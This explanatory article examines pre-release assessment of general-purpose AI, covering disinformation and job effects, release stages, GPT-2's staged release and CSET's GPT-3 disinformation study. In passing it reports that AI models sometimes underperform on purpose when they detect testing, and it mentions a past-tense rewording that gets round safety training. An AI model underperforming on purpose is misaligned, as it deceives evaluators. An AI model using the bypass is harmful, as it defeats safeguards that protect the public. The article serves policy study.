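# Assessing general-purpose AI before release: disinformation, productivity and the future of work

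## What is pre-release assessment of general-purpose AI?

A pre-release assessment is a structured study of an AI model's likely effects, done before the model is widely available. Developers of the most advanced models already test for a few dangers this way, chiefly help with weapons and cyberattacks. Effects on public debate and work are harder to study in advance. The main worry for public debate is disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. The effects on work raise both hope and fear, because a tool that makes workers more productive may also reduce the number of workers employers need.

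A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with input from more than 100 experts, contrasts such models with software for a single function or field. The breadth comes from training. Engineers expose a large network to an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, and an automatic process adjusts the strength of the connections inside it until the outputs improve, so engineers don't have to program each task separately. These connection strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The public usually uses a larger system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software,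 which can include filters that block harmful requests.

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that can do many things, including translate fluently between several dozen languages. Two people want to use it to produce good Polish. One is a propagandist who wants ten thousand idiomatic social media posts, and the other runs a translation firm with ten staff translators and would like to manage with fewer.

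### Testing a product that has no single use

Safety testing usually starts from a purpose. A maker of car brakes, for example, knows what the brakes are for and tests whether they do it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces one common method to industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings. Engineers examined each component for the ways it could fail and treated the sum of the results as the safety of the whole. The paper argues that this method breaks down where people and software interact with a great deal of freedom. For example, a translation model can work perfectly and still help someone spread propaganda.

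Early documents about AI models also relied on the model's purpose. The best known is the model card, a short statement of a model's intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, judged model cards less relevant to systems with many purposes, because the critical uses of such systems are often ones the developer expects but does not intend. A card that lists "translation" as an intended use would fit a propagandist and a translation firm equally well, so a reader would learn nothing about either.

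An assessor also cannot list every use and test each one. Bengio and colleagues point out that the variety of uses makes it very hard to design tests for all the ways a model might fail. They give the example of rewording a harmful request in the past tense, which can be enough to get round a model's safety training. Assessment is harder still when the developer is far removed from the people using its model. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, distinguish the upstream provider, which develops a model, from the downstream provider, which puts a product containing it on the market. The translation firm may well buy its software from a downstream provider, in which case the developer might never learn that the firm exists. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, warned that flaws in one model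 could pass to thousands of applications.

A general-purpose AI model can be assessed before release by its developer, by outsiders the developer hires, or by a government body. The developer knows the model best but, as Sherman and Eisenberg note, is tempted to leave out whatever would damage its reputation. Outsiders, such as auditors or "red-teamers" who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are more independent but often have less access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems, limited to national security risks and to 30 days before public release.

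### What release means, and what a developer can take back

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the division of models into open and closed, common in public debate, a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models available only to their developer to models whose components are all public. Four stages matter most for the propagandist and the translation firm.

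| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, since no outsider has an account or a copy |
| Selected testers | Auditors, red-teamers, a few trusted customers | Access, by closing a small number of accounts |
| Public service | Anyone with an account, through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests | Access for one user or for all; the developer can also change the safeguards for everyone at once |
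| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights | Almost nothing, since copies already downloaded keep working |

An assessment done before a general-purpose AI system is released to the public may still come after the company's own staff have started using it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

Staged release is a step between internal use and full public release. The developer first offers smaller versions of a model, or gives fewer people access, and studies the results before going further. OpenAI did this with a language model called GPT-2 in 2019. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes how auditors and expert red-teamers can get access before the general public. The method depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, which can fail. Solaiman recounts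 that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered the model only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can switch it off after release. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, O'Brien reported, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. But switching a model off does not undo the effects it has already had. A propagandist's posts stay online, and translators who lost their jobs in the first month do not get them back. Some of the model's capabilities may also outlast the service, because other developers can train a smaller model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues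 say this technique can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone can run or alter it. The term is looser than "open source", since the developer may keep the training data and code private and attach conditions to the licence. Websites that host the files can remove them, which hinders casual users but does little to stop a determined user who can find a copy elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and can run it without the developer's filters. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it.

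For an open-weight model, the assessor has to study both the original model and what a hostile person could turn it into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes a more cautious sequence in which the developer first offers the model as a service, watches for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if confident that little large-scale risk remains.

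### The propagandist and the translation firm

The propagandist's use is misuse, the deliberate harmful use of a model by a person or group. The firm's use is lawful and ordinary, and any harm it does belongs to a class that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued policymakers were neglecting. They observed that most discussion divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so focused on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They gave the European railway network of 1914 as an example of harm that fits neither category. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet on one reading (which historians still dispute) their interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped bring on a world war.

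A structural effect, in this sense, is a harm or benefit that arises from ordinary lawful use by many people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a practical test, which is whether changing a single actor's behaviour would reduce the risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses much the same test, and counts a harm as structural if a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's safety controls, would not have prevented it.

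The test gives different results for the two users. If the developer closes the propagandist's account, the campaign stops, or at least the propagandist has to find another tool. The developer can do this for as long as the model runs on its own servers. If the developer closes the translation firm's account instead, a competitor across town keeps using the model, cuts its prices and takes the work. Some customers stop paying for translation altogether and do it themselves. Hiring falls because of hundreds of separate decisions, all of them legal and most of them sensible, and closing any one account would not reverse it. Labour displacement is one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples.

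Later surveys of risk keep this division. Maham and Küspert put disinformation campaigns under misuse and labour-market disruption under "systemic risks". Bengio and colleagues also put manipulation under malicious use and effects on jobs under systemic risks. The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different legal meaning.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Maham and Küspert also list public discourse, alongside the labour market, among the things that over-hasty adoption might disrupt. Public debate can suffer even without propagandists if enough honest people pass on a model's errors. A structural effect can also be good, so predicting a large effect on work does not show that the effect will be harmful. The firm's customers may get cheaper translations, and people who could never afford a translator may be able to get translations.

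### From capability to harm

People arguing about whether a model is dangerous or will destroy jobs often fail to distinguish between what the model can do, how much it adds to existing tools, what people do with it, and what harm follows. Assessors can judge some of these much better than others before release.

A model's capability is the easiest thing to observe. An assessor can have the model translate 500 political posts into Polish and ask native speakers to grade the results. A developer can run this kind of test, called a capability evaluation, before any outsider has access. But the results may understate what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments. Even with an accurate score, an assessor learns only that harm is possible, because good Polish translation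 is as useful to a firm as it is to a propagandist.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with existing tools. Researchers usually measure it in an experiment with two groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the common design, in which one group has the AI tool and the other has only basic internet access. The choice of comparison can decide the result. For example, if free translation software already writes Polish well enough to fool Polish readers, a far better model gives a propagandist very little uplift. People in the comparison group can also spoil the experiment by using commercial AI at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support,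 and partly because safety and productivity researchers use it for different questions. The objection is fair, but the word is widely used, and its comparison with existing tools is useful.

Developers can measure uplift before release by having volunteers stand in for the real users, but they cannot assume that each small result is harmless. Bengio and colleagues make this point about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and technologies already pose. A series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if each is acceptable when compared with the one before.

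Actual use is a further question, as some invented figures for the translation firm show. Suppose each of its ten translators finishes 3,000 words a day with today's software and 5,000 with the new model, an uplift of two-thirds. If orders stay the same, six people can do the work of ten. If lower prices bring in two-thirds more orders, all ten keep their jobs. The experiment measures the same uplift in both cases because it doesn't include the customers, whose orders determine the number of jobs. The propagandist is no easier to predict, and might tire of the model's refusals and go back to paying human writers. Before release, an assessor can only estimate such choices or observe a small sample of them during a staged release, and that sample is unrepresentative because trusted testers are not propagandists.

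Harm comes last and is the hardest to observe early. Ten thousand posts do no damage if nobody reads them. Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into tests of capability, human interaction and effects on society. They explain that whether false content misleads people depends on who sees it and whether it is labelled, while its wider effects depend on things like fact-checkers and the habits of a country's media. For the translators, harm depends on whether they find other work, and at what pay. Some effects are too small to detect in any one user and show up only across a population. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the direct effects on society may remain unknown until after deployment, and suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as a first guide. Even after deployment, Solaiman notes, it can be difficult to trace an effect to a particular system.

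Assessors have mostly tested what is easiest to observe. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they could find for generative AI, up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few examined how people interact with the systems or how the systems affect society. A model can do well on capability tests and still cause problems in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

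## Why assess these risks before release instead of responding afterwards?

The classic argument against waiting for a technology to cause harm before responding comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can avoid a technology's bad effects only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. Early on it can make changes but doesn't know which ones it needs, and by the time it knows, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everyone can see these problems today, but whole cities now depend on the car.

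Technologies get harder to change as they come to depend on one another, because altering one means altering many. Change also gets harder politically, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, because groups form that have an interest in keeping the technology. A translation firm that has used a model for a year may have cut its staff, lowered its prices and promised customers faster delivery. Both the firm and its customers would lobby hard against losing the model.

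Collingridge thought reliable forecasts of a new technology's effects were impossible, though people often cite his dilemma as a reason to forecast better. He advised making correctable decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, such as the advice to keep several technical options open. Collingridge's advice applies to how a developer releases an AI model as much as to how long the developer tests it. Releasing a model as a service that the developer can switch off is fairly correctable, unlike publishing its weights.

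Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy, staying able to correct mistakes, needs the forecasts Collingridge had given up on. Staying able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. But Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, and that the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the first cars. The effects of most new AI models are also easier to predict, because assessors can draw on evidence from similar models that already have millions of users.

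### Reasons not to wait

The dilemma is most acute for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights. The developer of a hosted model can still act on what it learns after release. Once weights are public, a government responding to a harm has to direct its response at the people who use the model, or at the platforms and employers around them.

A second reason is that the developer knows things nobody else does. Among these, Bengio and colleagues list the model's training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests, much of which companies keep private. Outsiders can't rebuild a leading model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer also has reasons not to test thoroughly. Much of the harm would fall on other people, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers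 to a less careful rival. A rule for every developer would reduce that pressure.

The argument for assessing risks before release is stronger for disinformation than for jobs. A developer can find out privately that its model writes persuasive propaganda in Polish, but it has no private knowledge of how many translations people will order next year or what translation firms will do with their staff.

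The third reason is that AI capabilities improve from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues note, while major legislation usually takes years. US senators said much the same about themselves at a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the Judiciary Committee had just dealt with the abuse of children on social media, which had gone almost two decades without attention. Retraining workers is also slow. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that her company had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030.

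But the slowness of lawmaking and retraining also limits what an assessment just before release can do. If a law takes three years to pass and a translator needs two to enter another trade, a warning two months ahead comes too late to help lawmakers or the translator. For effects on work, this slowness is a better argument for making forecasts years in advance than for holding back a finished model.

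### How regulators took up the case

The 2023 hearing covered both elections and jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked the room to imagine that the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He then said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict public opinion and then tune their messages to sway voters. With an election due the next year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "one of my areas of greatest concern".

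The witnesses proposed different remedies for the two worries. Altman suggested that the government might license the most capable models and require tests before release. For elections, he also suggested disclosure rules and public education. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses rather than the technology, and wanted companies to assess the impact of the riskier uses.

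When Blumenthal turned to jobs, the discussion moved away from testing. Altman said the impact was very difficult to predict and that reducing it would mostly require government action. Montgomery talked about training. Marcus expected AI to replace a large fraction of human jobs eventually, but said nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that autumn's AI Safety Summit rather than a statement of policy, listed damage to the information environment among "societal harms" and disinformation campaigns under misuse. It also counted disruption of the labour market as a societal harm, but noted that 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940 and that new roles might again roughly offset the ones lost. It described safety testing as ad hoc and without established standards, which makes it harder to base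 release decisions on the results. The paper called for more research.

The governments at that summit also commissioned a regular review of the science, which named the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait and leave society exposed. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed this to "ineffective or even harmful", a somewhat stronger caution against acting early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew partly on the dilemma for its foundations.

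The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma but places more emphasis on how quickly the technology changes. A developer may have replaced a model twice by the time researchers have measured its effect on a labour market.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that industries have delayed regulation by arguing that governments should wait for better evidence, and cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They argue that the first aim of AI rules should be to produce the missing evidence, and set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. The tobacco comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because researchers already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, and nobody has evidence of that quality about AI and mass unemployment. But their proposal does not depend on the comparison,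 because a duty to study a model and share the results can be worth having even when the study is too weak to justify a ban.

### The case for responding later

The main objection to early assessment is that people are bad at it. The UK government's paper noted that recent progress in AI had far surpassed expert predictions in many areas and fallen short of them in others. Tests of finished products can mislead too, even when the product has a single purpose. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a prediction would come too late to be useful.

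Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of attempts to put a probability on AI risks. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents. Forecasters of AI disasters have no such records, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

The same uncertainty applies to reassuring forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor's own. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both examples are reasonable evidence about average effects in a technology's early years. A critical reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Averages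 can also hide job losses in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention translators and copywriters as exceptions, with substantial numbers of jobs already lost.

Delaying a model's release also deprives people of whatever good it would have done. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, because officials feared that encryption would help criminals. After courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example is stronger evidence against long prohibitions than against short tests, but a government that can delay a model for two months may be tempted to delay it for longer.

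Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A set of tests that costs every developer the same amount is a minor expense for the largest but may lead the smallest to give up. Critics of licensing noted that Altman, who argued for it in the Senate, ran the best-known AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a concentrated market makes the flaws of any one model more dangerous, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows once helped computer worms to spread. A capability threshold like the one Altman proposed would spare most small developers, though it would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

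Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can absorb harm whichever model causes it. That might mean a healthier press and better detection of fake accounts to counter the propagandist, and a stronger safety net and help with training for the translators. These measures would be useful even if the forecasts proved wrong.

The difficulty is that somebody has to pay for them in advance, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 essay that the US government's record here is underwhelming. They also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since a propagandist can use a new model without first reorganising a company, and that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to restrictions on who may have a model. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal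 scholarship, likewise reads their original argument as leaving room for laws on present harms such as misinformation and labour displacement.

### Learning through release

OpenAI argues against long delays. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a series of gradually more capable models and corrects problems as they appear. It argues that no laboratory can anticipate everything people will do with a model, and that society learns and adapts only through contact with real systems. It therefore considers it more dangerous to keep models private until they are very powerful, because the public would then meet them all at once. Altman told the senators that Photoshop fooled people for a while, until they got used to the idea that a picture might be fake. He expected the same with AI, "but on steroids".

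Experience gives this argument some support. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Ordinary users found the problem quickly. The UK government's paper says more generally that users and researchers often discover capabilities that testing before release missed.

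However, learning from release requires someone to watch for misuse and failures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of restrictions, complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious users employ AI. Competent influence operations try to stay hidden, so they are harder to notice than visible failures like Sydney's, which newspapers report within days.

The public may also adapt less than Altman hopes. The UK government's paper cites a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which 30% of British adults who go online were unsure whether what they saw there was true or did not consider the question. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Altman also worried at the hearing that users would use their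 own judgement less as models improved.

Lessons learned after a release can come too late for the people it harms. A translator who loses her job to the first model gains little from what policymakers learn in time for the second. Marcus told the senators that society had acted too slowly on social media and that many bad decisions "got locked in". Iterative deployment also requires enough time between releases for people to learn from each one, and competition tends to shorten that time.

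OpenAI has both assessed risks before release and responded to them afterwards. Altman said it spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much to test first and whether the results should be able to stop a release.

### What experts recommend

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts how well 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias. Seventy-six experts replied. They rated three measures highest overall. The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

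| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk | Experts who thought it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Audit by a third party before release | 62–87% | 98% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents also put third-party audits among the ten measures they would combine. Assessment before release therefore has broad support among these experts, as does incident reporting, which collects much of its evidence after release.

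The survey records opinions, and the sample leans towards people likely to favour caution. About 80% of respondents worked in universities or non-profit organisations and only 8% worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, which removes most of the practical objections. In their written comments, several experts doubted that a company could fairly assess a model it wanted to release, and some thought audits alone would miss complex or long-term risks.

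The four risks did not include labour-market impacts. Uuk and colleagues mention these in their introduction, but they took their risk categories from the EU's AI Act. The high ratings therefore don't show whether an early assessment would protect translators' jobs.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that testing a model properly would delay its release by two months, and that each month of delay deprives society of 10 units of benefit, or 20 in total. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model would cause 1,000 units of harm, which the developer could prevent if the tests revealed it. The value of the delay is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size and by the chance that the tests reveal it.

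| Chance that tests catch the harm | Expected harm averted | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% × 1,000 × 60% = 30 | 20 | Gain of 10 |
| 40% | 5% × 1,000 × 40% = 20 | 20 | Break even |
| 30% | 5% × 1,000 × 30% = 15 | 20 | Loss of 5 |

The danger is the same in every row, and only the quality of the tests changes. An advocate of delay must therefore address the quality of the tests as well as prove that the risk is serious.

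If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and could stop half the harm after release, testing first prevents only 500 units of harm. Even good tests are then worth only 15 units, less than the 20 lost to delay, so the case for waiting is stronger for open weights than for a hosted service. If a staged release gives some users early access and halves the loss from delay to 10 units, tests that catch the harm 30% of the time become worthwhile.

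Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise because nobody knows that the chance is 5%. If tests catch 60% of cases, the delay is worthwhile only if the true chance is above about 3.3%. Forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The calculation cannot settle a real decision, but it does show which numbers people disagree about.

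For disinformation, an assessor can begin to estimate some of these numbers by measuring how persuasive a model's output is and how often its safeguards stop a propagandist. Job losses are harder to include in the calculation. Even if an assessor could forecast perfectly that six of the firm's ten translators will lose their work, the developer would have no fault to fix, because the model is doing what its customers want. The forecast averts harm only if a government or an employer acts on it, and two months is rarely long enough for that. The case for delaying a release therefore depends on how well an assessor can measure the risk and, for jobs, on whether anyone can use the measurement in time.

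## How did developers first study these risks before release?

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, partly with outside researchers, studied how four of its models might affect public debate or work. Some of the studies came before a model's release and others shortly after. Far stronger models have since replaced all four, but assessors still use several of the methods and face most of the same difficulties.

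### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights) and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI explained in *Better Language Models* that it would not release this version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment.

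The small version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It published the weights each time, so it could not withdraw a released version and could only hold back the next one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models.

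Four research institutions used some of that time to study the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's text after it was retrained on a particular subject. In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months. It said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan, but it did not specify how bad the findings would have to be.

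The best-known result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The gap is small partly because about one reader in six did not find the real articles credible. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person generated the GPT-2 samples and picked some to show to readers. This is a sensible design, since a propagandist would also throw away bad drafts. But it measures a model working with an editor, and the percentage does not show how many drafts the editor rejected or how much labour the model saved.

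In the post announcing its release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

### The dispute over withholding the model

Many academics who worked on language were unimpressed, pointing out that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. Some suspected that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence, but took no position on whether the company should have withheld the model.

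A more practical objection was that anyone with enough money could build a copy of GPT-2. Howard (2019) estimated the price in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so training it would take roughly 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that to $100,000. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and train the model in ten months for around $20,000.

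Howard thought that copying the model would take at least a couple of months, so withholding it gave people some time to prepare. But a foreign government trying to swing an election could afford $100,000 much more easily than a small organisation trying to build defences against such interference. Withholding the model therefore held up defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. Howard was openly unsure whether OpenAI should release it.

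Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, the creation of fake grassroots support. When someone flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, people could identify the comments as fake because nearly all followed the same format. A language model could write each one differently at almost no cost. Zelikman accepted that a copy of the model would probably appear within months, and that governments and large corporations could build their own. He still thought withholding GPT-2 was worthwhile, as practice on a fairly harmless model before a more dangerous one arrived.

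By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The developers of Grover, a similar system for writing news articles, withheld their larger versions, and so did the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could not stop others from building a copy, but for about six months its example seems to have helped persuade several capable groups not to publish one.

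OpenAI released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing. It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build their own models anyway. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people ran downloaded copies on their own computers, where OpenAI had no record of what they generated, and until then they had only had the smaller versions.

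The staged release changed when people got GPT-2, but the studies did not stop any version from coming out. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, which helped develop Grover, applauded the gradual release but doubted that it deserved "all the fanfare".

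The Stanford survey later suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access to a model. A developer that chooses its own testers can also drop them, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently.

### Why detection did not solve the problem

GPT-2 would have been less worrying if social media companies could have recognised its output and removed it. OpenAI found that automatic detectors had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but thought that a system in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99%. On a platform with many posts, even a small error rate produces a large number of mistakes.

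Suppose a platform carries a million articles, 10,000 (1%) written by a model and 990,000 by humans, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds.

| Detector's accuracy | Synthetic articles it flags | Human articles it flags by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

With 95% accuracy on both human and synthetic articles, the detector finds nearly all the synthetic ones, but about five out of every six articles it flags are by people. This is because human articles outnumber synthetic ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the human articles is far more than 95% of the synthetic ones. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete 49,500 human-written articles for every million articles it checked.

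The result depends heavily on how common synthetic text is. If models wrote half of the million articles, the same detector would flag 475,000 correctly and 25,000 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be right. But the platform would still wrongly accuse 25,000 people, and it would not know in advance what share of the articles was synthetic.

A propagandist can make detection harder still by retraining a model on new text, which OpenAI found lowered the detectors' accuracy, or by generating many versions of a post and keeping one that the detector misses. Larger models' outputs were also harder to detect, although training detectors on such outputs improved them. OpenAI concluded that detection would also need human judgement and information about a text, such as where it came from. For example, a platform that cannot tell who wrote a post may still notice that 400 accounts were opened on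 the same afternoon.

### GPT-3 and the Georgetown study

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the next model in the series, in 2020. The company gave early access to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wanted to know whether the model could write for a disinformation campaign. They published their findings in May 2021, before GPT-3 was open to the public.

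CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* examines what it calls a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, GPT-3 produces a batch of text, and the person keeps the best of it and adjusts the prompt. It reports results for six tasks common in modern disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
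| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story with a given worldview | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article to support a different conclusion | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent a new conspiracy theory in the style of QAnon | Copied the style easily, but with unknown effect on potential believers |
| Wedging | Write messages aimed at members of a particular race or religion | With a human, produced credible messages in minutes, some of them racist |
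| Persuasion | Change people's views on a political question | With a human, changed some survey answers |

Only the persuasion result concerns changes in readers' opinions. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. This is striking, but a doubling can mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and the change may not have lasted. Researchers have since run much larger trials of persuasion.

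CSET compared GPT-3 with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the best-known effort to interfere in the 2016 US election. That effort relied on hundreds of people. The researchers told Axios for *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that no existing system could replace the whole agency. Researcher Ben Buchanan thought the model's real power was scale, because an operator could try out many versions of a message. This is close to a finding about productivity, since GPT-3 would let a propagandist produce more with the same staff, as a translation model does for a translation firm.

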